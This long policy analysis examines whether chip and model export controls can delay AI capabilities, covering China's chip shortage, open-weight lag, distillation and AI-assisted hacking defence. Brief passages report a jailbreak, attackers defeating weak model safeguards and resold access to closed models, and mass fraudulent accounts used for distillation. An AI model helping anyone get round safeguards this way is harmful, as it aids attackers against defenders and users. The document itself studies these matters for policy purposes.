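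Loss is an incomplete measure because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success. Models with similar losses can therefore differ widely in what they can do. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives a similar example from Anthropic, whose Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson argue that using more compute for reasoning also brings diminishing returns, but their data on this are sparse.

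OpenAI's 2026 figures are evidence that the leaders have not yet reached the flat part of the curve. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes them as confirmation from inside a closed laboratory that pretraining still produces gains. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then fell sharply from GPT-5.3 onwards. Mowshowitz also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the sudden change could be an artefact of measurement. OpenAI tested the models on a small set of its own code, and it is unclear whether it corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens.

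Even a real drop would not settle the dispute, because it could have come from larger training runs or better algorithms. If larger runs caused it, compute still gives the leaders a substantial advantage. The drop would be weak evidence about returns to compute if it came from better algorithms, and smaller developers will benefit too once those algorithms spread. Telling the two causes apart requires figures for the compute used to train each model, which OpenAI has not released.

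Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson acknowledge that their argument may fail in competitive settings, where each side's gain is the other's loss, and for models that learn from something other than human text. Both exceptions matter for a country trying to stay ahead of a military rival. They conclude that restricting chips may not be enough and that governments may also have to regulate data, algorithms and new research. Such rules would be much harder to enforce, because algorithms are ideas and spread as easily as published weights.

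The dispute matters much less for a control meant to prevent misuse, because the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability falls whether or not the leaders keep their advantage. At the rates in the MIT brief, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in a little over three years and $1,000 in about eight. With g at 6 and the same improvement in chips, the cost would fall to $1 million in about two years and to $1,000 in about five and a half. These figures assume that the best algorithms work as well in a $1,000 run as in a $100 million one. Josephson's results suggest they do not, so the smallest developers would probably have to wait longer.

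## What chip controls can still withhold once models are public

In November 2026, BIS issued a rule that formally removed the AI Diffusion Rule's classification for model weights, which BIS had not enforced since May 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The November rule also tightened chip controls by requiring licences for chips in overseas data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Whether public models make such chip controls pointless depends on what else a country needs chips for once it has a good model.

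### Three uses for chips

A developer uses chips to train its next model, run research experiments and serve the models it already has. If it downloads a public model, it doesn't have to train that model itself, and it can use the download as a starting point for further training. But it still needs chips to serve users, and it needs them for new experiments and training runs if it wants to reach the frontier itself.

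Experiments account for most of what AI developers spend on compute, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, even though both can copy methods that richer rivals have already tested.

Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. A country that had 10% of that capacity at the start of the year and got no new chips would have had about 2% at the end.

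Running more agents may also speed up research. Epoch AI expects the companies with the most chips to use more copies of their best models for AI research, which could widen the gap in capability even if the gap in chips stayed the same. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought this benefit was still small.

### Two states with the same model

Suppose two states download the same open-weight model, which is about as demanding to run as Kimi K2.6. State A has a million Blackwell chips and State B has 100,000. Each uses 67% of its chips to run the model, 20% for experiments and 13% for a final 90-day training run.

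The table uses the serving rate worked out earlier from Epoch AI's figures, at which 67,000 chips give each of 10 million workers a million tokens a day. It also assumes that a chip sustains 10^15 operations a second in training and that one experiment takes 10^24 operations.

| Use of chips | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Workers served | 100 million | 10 million |
| Experiments in 90 days | About 1,550 | About 155 |
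| Size of the final training run | 10^27 operations | 10^26 operations |

On the first day, anyone in either state who asks the model the same question gets an equally good answer. B's disadvantage is in quantity. The foreign availability test has a quantity condition, which a weights file easily meets but a chip does not. If B tried to serve 100 million workers, as A does, each would get 100,000 tokens a day, about half of what an agent can use on a single task.

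The two states do not stay equal for long, because A's next model uses ten times as many operations as B's. By the lag formula, B would need about 15 months to match it if efficiency grew sixfold a year.

B could avoid most of that lag by putting all 100,000 chips into the training run. It would then reach 7.8 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, and its model would be less than two months behind A's. But it would have to cut off its 10 million workers and cancel its experiments, because it doesn't have enough chips for both a model close to the frontier and widespread use of AI. A country can therefore have a short capability lag and still be severely short of chips.

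If other developers keep publishing good models, B could stop training its own and use all its chips to run those models. It would then serve about 15 million workers, 50% more than before, but still only 15% of A's total.

### Are Chinese developers short of chips?

In August 2026, Dowson Tong, who runs Tencent's cloud business, wrote in a company publication that a serious shortage of compute had slowed Tencent's model training and product development (Yicai, *腾讯高管回应“腾讯做AI慢了”质疑*, 2026). He was responding to criticism that Tencent had been slow in AI, so he had a motive to blame the shortage.

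The November rule brought more warnings. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that everyone in China would have less advanced compute to work with, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). He also said that the next version of Tencent's Hunyuan model might take longer, but that the company was getting more from its chips every year (TMTPost, *腾讯：可能需要更长时间才能推出下一个版本模型*, 2026). Alibaba's chief executive said the company might scale back its long-term plans for data centres.

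The services show signs of shortage too. Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions after it launched Kimi K3 in July, although developers could still reach the model through its API. The pause alone doesn't show that export controls caused the shortage, because chips were scarce everywhere in 2026 and a rush of customers can overwhelm any company.

*Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) cites a Maybank analyst who says that SMIC, China's top chipmaker, is running at 98% of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek must wait more than a year for the latest chips. Nvidia had 55% of China's AI chip market in 2025, so its competitors there would have to more than double their sales to replace it completely.

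Chinese companies have made up part of the shortfall by renting chips abroad. The consultancy Hutong Research estimates that overseas data centres supply about 30% of the AI computing power available to them. Before the new rule, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, expected this overseas capacity to grow during 2027 from the equivalent of about 1 million Nvidia H100 chips to 2.8 million. The rule therefore threatens more future capacity than existing capacity.

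The licence requirement is meant to stop companies from getting round the existing restrictions by renting (BIS, 2026). It applies above 12 million units of processing performance, counted across linked data centres. That is about 760 H100s, well under half the size of the cluster on which DeepSeek trained V3. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

Some effects came quickly. According to Kok and colleagues, at least two companies that build Nvidia servers suspended deliveries to customers in South-East Asia, and bankers stopped work on a $480 million loan for chips at a Malaysian data centre meant to serve ByteDance, TikTok's owner.

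China's own policy contributes to the shortage, so American controls can't be credited with all of it. Beijing has urged companies to use domestic chips, and it withheld approval for about 600,000 Nvidia H200s to enter from Hong Kong. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100 and has more memory, so they would have matched more than half of China's rented overseas capacity. Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China, although it had some American licences to do so.

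### Do the controls speed up China's own chips?

Critics argue that denying chips to China encourages it to make its own, so controls that delay it today could lose that effect later. Deccan Chronicle's AFP story *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) reports that experts expect the November rule to restrict access in the short term and give Beijing another reason to develop advanced chips. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* (2026) reports that Chinese AI chip designers are partnering with domestic suppliers and developing key technologies themselves.

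China has domestic chips to build on. In September, Alibaba introduced the Zhenwu V900, which its chief executive called the most powerful AI chip in China. Lau expects domestic chips to take over a growing share of Tencent's inference. *China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) describes Huawei, which the first Trump administration tried to cripple, as increasingly central to what remains of China's chip supply.

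*Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* (Chen, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, gives a more specific example. It reports that more than ten Chinese chipmakers had their chips ready to run a new SenseTime model, SenseNova Loop-9B, on the day of its release. But the name implies that the model has only 9 billion weights, so it would fit easily on a gaming card, and running it takes far less computing power than training a frontier model.

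SMIC is almost full, so extra demand for domestic chips mostly lengthens the wait at first. New factories take years to build and need equipment that the United States also restricts. Beijing's treatment of the H200s suggests that it would promote domestic chips even if Washington lifted every control. But the controls give private companies a stronger reason to join that effort, since many of them bought Nvidia's chips when they could.

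Epoch AI thinks the gap between American and Chinese developers is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, because China can't expand its chip production that quickly. Epoch is much less certain about what happens after that. The substitution argument is therefore weak against a control meant to gain a few years, but stronger against one meant to last a decade.

### Why open-weight models are so close

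The shortage makes the short capability lag puzzling. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. A developer with a tenth of the leader's training compute should trail by about 15 months, yet Epoch AI put the average lag of open-weight models in early 2026 at four months. A government that wants to widen the lag needs to know which of several explanations matter most.

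In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, Lambert argues that Moonshot caught up mainly by doing the same engineering work as OpenAI and Anthropic, and doing it well. Moonshot says that changes to its architecture, data and training made Kimi K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2, which was about a year older. That is less than the sixfold yearly gain that Epoch AI estimates for the field as a whole. Unless Moonshot's figure leaves out large gains from later stages of training, this gain doesn't explain how the company made up for having fewer chips.

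Another part of Lambert's explanation resembles State B's choice. Chinese developers had fewer users to serve, so they could spend a larger share of their chips on training. They will lose this advantage as their models become popular, and it may have been an early sign of this when Moonshot paused subscriptions.

Epoch AI doubts that developers with little compute invent better methods than those with more. A shortage pushes them to economize and take risks, and DeepSeek has come up with several important techniques, but testing new ideas takes chips. Richer companies can also pay more for talent. Salaries for junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic are about twice those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power.

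Copying other people's methods takes fewer resources than inventing them. After Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts protein shapes, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, despite limited public information. Chinese developers also borrow heavily from one another. People in the industry told AI Proem, for *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, that DeepSeek publishes a near-frontier base model and other Chinese developers close the remaining gap through post-training.

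Published research can't easily explain why a poorer developer gains on a richer one, because the richer one reads the same papers. Epoch AI adds that even if a developer learned a rival's method on the day of release, it would need perhaps three months for a new training run, and the rival would keep improving during that time.

Developers may also have more chips than official figures suggest. Besides renting abroad, some Chinese companies use smuggled Nvidia chips, and Lambert has heard that getting around export controls gives them meaningful amounts of training compute. Nobody has reliable figures, but if the amount is large, the gap in compute is smaller than it looks and there is less of a puzzle to explain.

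### How much distillation contributes

The most disputed explanation is distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* puts the total for Moonshot and MiniMax at 150 to 400 billion tokens. Lambert thinks this is enough to meaningfully improve a model's post-training. Olmo 3, an open American model he worked on, had 20 billion tokens of similar data. DeepSeek's share was too small to matter much.

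Lambert still doesn't think distillation is the main reason Chinese developers keep up. Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* explains that a stronger model's answers help most early in post-training, when the student model learns by imitating them. Most of the work comes later. In reinforcement learning, the student must generate its own attempts, which takes most of the compute, and another model's attempts can't replace them. Distillation therefore matters less as developers rely more on reinforcement learning.

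Choosing a teacher model is also difficult. Researchers who build open training datasets have often found that a smaller model teaches better than the strongest one, and a badly matched teacher can make the student worse.

Lambert thinks Claude Fable 5 is unlikely to have affected Kimi K3, contrary to the accusation by White House science adviser Michael Kratsios. The dates support Lambert, because the June export order meant that Fable 5 had been on sale for only about 18 days when Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16. Earlier Claude models could still have contributed.

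Lambert has not always sounded this firm. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) wrote that distillation probably explained much of the catching up, though it seemed less relevant with the rise of reinforcement learning. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) is closer to Lambert's later view. It accepts that a stronger model's outputs are an excellent way to start teaching a model to reason, but denies that they are the main driver of Chinese progress.

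Epoch AI gives distillation a larger role. It considers three ways a developer with little compute could keep up: innovating faster, copying methods and distillation. It finds distillation the most convincing. From patchy evidence, it guesses that distillation can cut the compute needed for broadly similar abilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Olmo 3, for instance, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one of the techniques used, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper bound on its contribution.

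Distilled models take less computing power to run than the larger models they learn from, but they are less capable. When DeepSeek trained smaller Qwen models on R1's outputs, a version with 32 billion weights scored 62% on graduate-level science questions, compared with 72% for R1. A version with 1.5 billion weights scored 34%. Distilled models may also do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use.

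The disagreement over distillation matters because, if distillation cuts the compute needed to a third and efficiency grows sixfold a year, it is worth about seven months of progress. Lambert doubts that its effect on the lag would be easy to measure.

### What would widen the lag

When these causes combine, their effects multiply. Suppose a Chinese developer has a tenth of its American rival's chips but uses twice as large a share of them for its final training run, and distillation cuts the compute it needs to a third. The tenfold gap then shrinks to a factor of 10 / (2 × 3), or about 1.7. The table shows how the lag changes if the developer then loses some of these advantages, assuming that efficiency grows sixfold a year and both companies' compute budgets otherwise stay constant.

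| What the developer loses | Remaining gap in training compute | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.7-fold | 3 months |
| Rented foreign chips, 30% of its total | 2.4-fold | 6 months |
| Distillation | 5-fold | 11 months |
| Both | 7.1-fold | 13 months |

The factors of two and three are invented, but the example shows how the two kinds of control differ. Losing 30% of its chips delays the developer by about two and a half months, whatever explains the rest of the gap. The effect of ending distillation depends entirely on how much distillation contributes. If the threefold saving came from skill instead, banning distillation would cause no delay, while losing the chips would delay the developer just as long.

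The developer could partly offset a loss of chips by reassigning some that serve its users. It could also distill from an open model instead of a closed one. Lambert points out that open-weight models are now good enough to serve as teachers, so cutting off access to Claude would not end distillation. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* likewise predicts only a temporary setback, which would hurt independent developers most because large technology companies have plenty of their own data.

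Chip controls are also easier to enforce. The 24,000 accounts show how hard it is to keep determined customers off a service sold to millions, and Lambert thinks restricting chip sales would have far more effect than trying to stop distillation. Lambert also describes distillation as a way for a company with money but few chips to get extra compute, because the American developer's chips produce the data. Tighter chip controls therefore make distillation more attractive.

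If Chinese developers copy American methods mainly from published research, export controls on chips and models do little to prevent it. American companies could slow the copying by publishing less, as they already do, but they cannot stop Chinese developers from sharing methods with one another. Chip controls would still make those developers slower to test a borrowed method and train a model with it.

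The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports that American AI companies are now cracking down on distillation while the government restricts chips. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says Chinese models could lag by up to nine months as a result. The two measures began to tighten at about the same time, so a longer lag in 2027 would not show which one caused it.

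### Could the supply of open weights stop?

Developers can stop publishing new weights, though they can't recall those already published. On November 16, 2026, Alibaba launched its flagship Qwen4-Max without releasing the weights, and said it would make smaller versions available soon (Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026), a Bloomberg story).

This was less of a change than it looked, because Alibaba was returning to its usual practice after one exception. *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a Korean summary of the launch, reports that Qwen3.8-Max, from August, was the first model in the Max line with public weights.

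The best open-weight model remained available after Alibaba decided to withhold the weights of Qwen4-Max. By Alibaba's own figures, Qwen4-Max came first on only 4 of 16 benchmarks. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, reports that it scored 48.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of agents, against 67.2 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1. As long as one strong developer keeps publishing its weights, the others can close their models without lengthening the capability lag.

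Companies have moved both toward and away from open models. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wrote an essay in 2024 called "Open Source AI is the Path Forward", and two years later the company was backing away from open releases. Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models after the success of DeepSeek R1.

In Lambert's account, Chinese developers first published their weights to attract users, attention and feedback, especially in California. They also have political encouragement from Xi Jinping, who committed China to open-source AI in a speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026. But that commitment does not oblige any particular company to publish its best model, and four months later Alibaba did not publish its own.

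A lack of funding may be the greater threat to the supply of open models. Lambert's *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) argues that economics alone determines who publishes them. He expected Chinese open-weight developers to start having trouble raising money as early as late 2026, and their models to show the effect three to nine months later.

Chip controls could affect whether Moonshot publishes its next model. According to the Maybank analyst, Moonshot is among the companies most exposed to the November rule because it may have to rent computing power from its rivals. It has a reason to keep the model closed, since it needs revenue to pay for scarce chips. But if it publishes the model, foreign hosts can run it on chips that Moonshot cannot get. It is hard to predict which consideration will matter more to the company.

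Lambert doesn't think governments can end the supply of open models, because training a model near the frontier costs little compared with running models at scale. If the United States banned open models above a certain size, another country would eventually train and publish them. This argument is more convincing for models some way behind the frontier than for the very best, since the open-weight lag in December 2026 would have been about three months longer without Chinese releases.

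If everyone stopped publishing model weights, the capability lag would grow by a month every month, and withholding a new closed model from criminals would delay them longer and longer. People would still have Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Chinese state would lose much less, because Chinese companies would keep training models and could supply them to the government and the armed forces without publishing them. Only a shortage of chips would limit how good those models were and how many copies China could run.

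## How much delay justifies a control

Withholding a closed model usually delays other people by a few months. Whether that delay justifies a control depends on how the time is used. Toner calls the period between when a capability first appears and when it becomes widely available an adaptation buffer, because defenders can use it to prepare. Much of the policy debate is about whether governments should focus on lengthening the buffer or on using it.

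### Withholding or preparing

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues in detail for denying "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states, AI that could help them build a weapon of mass destruction. Threats of retaliation may restrain a superpower, but terrorists are less predictable, so governments have to limit what terrorists can do.

They would treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that named the recipient, inspectors would check that the recipient still had the chips, and chips could shut themselves down if they were moved to a prohibited country. Developers would guard their weights against terrorists and disloyal staff, and check the identity of customers who wanted help with dangerous subjects. Countries would also agree not to allow open-weight models with expert-level virology skills.

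The plan does not include keeping American models secret from other superpowers. The paper considers such secrecy implausible, partly because Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of the researchers at most American AI companies. It argues that publishing dangerous weights may be a far greater threat than theft by a rival state, because terrorists could then use them.

Toner objects that uranium is a bad comparison because the compute needed for any fixed capability keeps shrinking. Toner reads the plan as an attempt to stop the spread indefinitely, but Hendrycks and colleagues write that nonproliferation is "not a permanent solution" and that it gives governments time to make society more resilient. That is close to Toner's own position, and the remaining dispute is over how intrusive a government should be to gain the time.

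The plan also needs China's help, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that China shares an interest in the plan, since no great power gains from arming terrorists. Chan, in *AI risks from non-state actors*, also sees a shared interest, and suggests common safety limits so that misusers cannot turn to whichever country has the less restrictive models. In a response to Chan, Michael O'Hanlon points out that computers and biology laboratories lack the large, distinctive sites that make other weapons easier to control. Satellites can detect a cluster big enough to train a frontier model, but may miss one that only runs a published model.

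Toner would accept that capabilities spread and would focus on the buffer, the time to prepare before a dangerous capability becomes widely available. Governments can lengthen it with limited measures that postpone wide access, or by forecasting the capability before any model has it so that preparation can start earlier. Meanwhile they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, invest in vaccines that work against many pathogens, and help power companies and other critical services improve their security.

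Toner admits that this could fail. The buffer might be too short, several threats might arrive together, or a new technique might suddenly make already published models much better at hacking. Toner argues that preparing is still a better bet than clamping down on access.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* why preparation should matter more as time passes. Controlling what models can do, or who gets them, is manageable with a handful of developers. By 2024, 29 organizations had trained models with more compute than GPT-3. As more organizations do so, a control on a fixed capability would eventually have to cover small companies and perhaps individuals.

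Protective measures fall into three groups, according to when they interrupt an attack. If a terrorist might hack a power grid, governments can make the attempt harder or riskier (avoidance), for instance through agreements to track down and prosecute attackers. Grid operators can find and repair flaws in their systems (defence). Hospitals can install backup power, and cities can rehearse restarting the grid (remedy). These measures help whichever model the attacker used and wherever it came from.

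The weakness of this approach is that institutions are slow. Bernardi and colleagues note that societies took decades to act on smoking after its harms were widely understood, and that AI may create problems faster than governments can respond. They therefore recommend adaptation alongside controls, and ask developers to release models in stages to give everyone else more time to adapt.

In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan are more sceptical of controls. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The more of these features it has, the stronger the justification it needs. The June 2026 order against Anthropic arguably had all three. It followed a report of a jailbreak, not an attack,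 it cut off law-abiding customers, and it took the form of a private letter from a government department.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that nuclear controls, though enormously expensive, were at least partly enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium. They argue that AI has no such physical bottleneck and that rival states can match the frontier within months. A government that wanted to withhold a capability would have to control open models as well as closed ones, and perhaps research too. They think chip export controls can modestly help protect a national lead but are far less effective at keeping dangerous capabilities from the public.

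Their alternative relies on governments making schools, hospitals and power grids more resilient, which they admit governments have mostly neglected to do. That work takes legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas an access order takes one signature. They reply that a country relying on access controls is brittle, because a single breakthrough in cheap training could expose everyone at once. This is a good reason to prepare, but it does not rule out a short control that imposes little burden in the meantime. They also accept that testing models before release could give defenders useful time.

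### Have defenders used the time?

Hacking is the best test so far. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies and open-source projects access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable model. At the end of August, Z.ai published GLM-5.3, a somewhat weaker model that could also build complete exploits by itself. By that measure, defenders had a head start of about 143 days.

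Finding flaws was quick, but fixing them took longer. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reported in October that Glasswing had verified at least 129,000 flaws. The table shows the flaws that Anthropic reported to maintainers of open-source software. The May figures come from a post archived by Openwall (2026), and the November figures come from Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026).

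| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

The security company VulnCheck reached a lower count. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger in November, 4,866 more that maintainers had received, and 193 that Anthropic had yet to report. Garrity's post, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), adds that the ledger gained only 15 fixes between September 8 and November 2, while Anthropic's total findings grew by nearly 12,000.

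KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, explains why the two counts differ. Anthropic's 629 includes every reported flaw for which a maintainer has released a fix, whether or not the maintainer answered the report, but only 217 of those have the status "fixed" in the ledger. The higher figure is therefore a better measure of how much software has become safer. KIberblick also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products.

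Even by Anthropic's count, the backlog was growing. Between May and November, maintainers patched about 100 flaws a month while Anthropic reported about 650. At that pace they would need nearly four years to clear the 4,458 unpatched reports. They would probably need less time, because many reports were recent and not all describe real flaws. Anthropic sent 3,225 of them without an outside check. The maintainers of cURL, a widely used program, had rejected 19 of the 34 reports they had published by November.

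Patches work only once people install them, which also takes time. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports a median of 87 days for flaws that attackers are known to exploit. If installation took 87 of the 143 days, defenders would have had eight weeks to find a flaw, confirm it and write the patch. Attackers move much faster. In the third quarter of 2026, 71% of exploitation began within a week of a flaw's disclosure, according to figures from the security company Rapid7 cited in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026).

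Governments had warning too. In the spring, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to expect a surge of urgent updates, as The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* reported. By July the British government was developing Cyber Shield, a plan for using AI agents in national cyber defence, according to ICAEW's *cyber roundup the risk of falling behind*. But it was still only a blueprint, and the buffer for exploit-building ended in August.

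The preparations seemed to work at first. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in late September that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates and that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. But on November 24 the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026). Attackers were combining automated hacking software with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to closed ones.

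The rise in AI-driven attacks began within weeks of GLM-5.3's release, but the timing is weak evidence that GLM-5.3 caused it. An analyst at the security company CrowdStrike told a conference that attackers were getting good results from older models whose safeguards are easy to defeat, such as DeepSeek's. In one attack on a healthcare organization in Argentina, an agent with rudimentary instructions found and exploited a flaw in 90 minutes. The NCSC said that none of the attacks it had seen used new weaknesses, and that standard security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, writes that organizations that neglect basic security have a shrinking margin for error.

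Withholding Mythos-class models for longer would have done little to stop attacks like these. Many victims had left known weaknesses unfixed since long before April, and a few more months would probably not have changed that. Large software companies seem to have used the delay well, but volunteer maintainers and badly protected organizations benefited much less.

### When six months is enough

A control is worth imposing if the harm it prevents is greater than its cost:

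added delay × harm avoided per month of delay > cost of the control

The harm avoided per month depends largely on how fast defenders work. Suppose a new closed model can break into a common type of industrial computer, and that criminals with the same ability would promptly do $12 billion of damage. Defenders secure these computers at a steady pace. Withholding the model costs $4 billion in lost sales and useful work, and an open-weight equivalent will appear in six months. These figures are illustrative.

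Whether a six-month lag justifies the control's $4 billion cost depends on how long the defences take. If they take four months, every computer is safe before criminals get an equivalent model, so the control prevents the full $12 billion of damage. If they take three years, only a sixth of the computers are safe after six months, so the control prevents $2 billion of damage and isn't worth its cost.

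The added delay varies across the table. It can be shorter than the lag if, for example, criminals can buy stolen access to the closed model.

| Added delay | Damage prevented, defences take 4 months | Damage prevented, defences take 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 |
| 1 month | $3 billion | $0.3 billion |
| 2 months | $6 billion | $0.7 billion |
| 6 months | $12 billion | $2 billion |
| 12 months | $12 billion | $4 billion |

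Two months of delay with fast defences prevents three times as much damage as six months with slow ones. A short lag therefore doesn't show that a control is futile, and a longer one doesn't show that it is worthwhile. The delay at which the control just pays for itself is

break-even delay = cost × time needed for defences / damage without defences

This gives about 1.3 months for the fast defences and 12 months for the slow ones. With fast defences, keeping the control after the fourth month adds costs without preventing further damage.

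The result depends on criminals striking promptly. Suppose instead that they do $1 billion of damage a month until the defences are finished. If the defences take four months, a six-month delay prevents $4 billion of damage, which only just covers the cost. If they take three years, the same delay prevents $6 billion. Under this assumption, slower defences make the control more worthwhile, because each month of delay prevents a month of crime even if nobody prepares.

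Real cyberattacks fit both patterns. The Rapid7 figures suggest that attackers hurry once they learn of a flaw, but the NCSC's finding that they still exploit old weaknesses suggests some damage continues for years. For a single catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic, delay without preparation may only postpone the event. A government needs to know which pattern it faces before it can judge what a month of delay is worth.

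Good forecasts can replace a control. If defenders in the four-month example had three months' warning before the closed model appeared, they would already have secured three quarters of the computers. The control could then prevent only $3 billion of damage, less than it costs. A developer can also make a government control unnecessary by restricting its own model. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, so an official ban on selling it to the public would have added almost no delay.

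A badly designed control can slow defenders down. The June order led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 for partners who were using it to protect their systems, and some waited two weeks to get it back. A control meant to give defenders time should exempt them.

The size of the possible damage matters as much as the timing. If the damage in the example were $120 billion, a six-month delay would prevent $20 billion of it even if defences took three years. This is the best argument for Hendrycks and colleagues' focus on biological weapons. But it depends on the expected damage, which is the cost of a pandemic multiplied by the chance that a particular model would help cause one, and nobody can estimate that chance well.

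### The tipping point for misuse

The most important signal for a control meant to prevent misuse is the capability lag in the specific skill that attackers would use. The control becomes futile once an open-weight model has that skill and attackers can remove or bypass the model's safeguards. It stops being worthwhile earlier, when the remaining wait for such a model falls below the break-even delay.

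Recent estimates put the hacking lag at four to seven months. That is long enough for a well-staffed software company to fix its products, and perhaps for its customers to install the patches, but too short for a hospital or power company that has to replace old equipment. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warned in November that Britain would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, and blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving old weaknesses in place. Withholding a new model for a few months can therefore help software companies enough to be worthwhile, provided they get to use it in the meantime, but it would do little for hospitals, which need money and new equipment.

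There is less evidence about how much hacking damage a month of delay prevents. By November, attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 publicly listed flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported a similar rate in July for flaws found with AI generally. The rates might be low because defenders fixed the flaws first, or because attackers had easier ways in. They provide little evidence about flaws that attackers find with AI and keep to themselves.

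The inference price reaches the important threshold when an attack costs less than the attacker expects to gain from it. A working browser exploit built with GLM-5.3 costs roughly $1,000, so attacks on valuable targets are already past that threshold. Johnson writes that attackers no longer face meaningful financial limits in choosing targets. The cost of training would become the main signal only if developers stopped publishing weights.

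For biology, officials cannot work out a tipping point because they have no reliable estimate of the lag and the defences take very different amounts of time. A government could probably act fairly quickly to make DNA suppliers screen their orders, while a universal flu vaccine could take many years. Given this uncertainty, a government might withhold a model because the potential harm is so large, but it should start on the quick defences at once, since they are useful whatever the lag is.

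### The tipping point for slowing a rival

When a government wants to slow a rival state, each month of delay is worth whatever the government gains from facing a rival with less AI, or worse AI, during that month, even if no defences are finished in that time. The capability lag is a poor measure of that gain, because a country can have models close to the frontier and still lack the chips to use them widely.

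Chip controls stop holding back a rival's models when the rival has enough chips for a final training run as effective as the leader's, without cancelling its experiments or cutting off its users. The rival is nearing that point if its training compute is rising towards 100% of the leader's.

Comparing the price of running the same open-weight model inside a country and elsewhere can show whether the country is short of chips for everyday use. If companies there can buy tokens at about the world price, without queues or rationing, the control no longer limits how widely the country can use AI. Chinese companies reported shortages in late 2026, which suggests that China had not reached that point.

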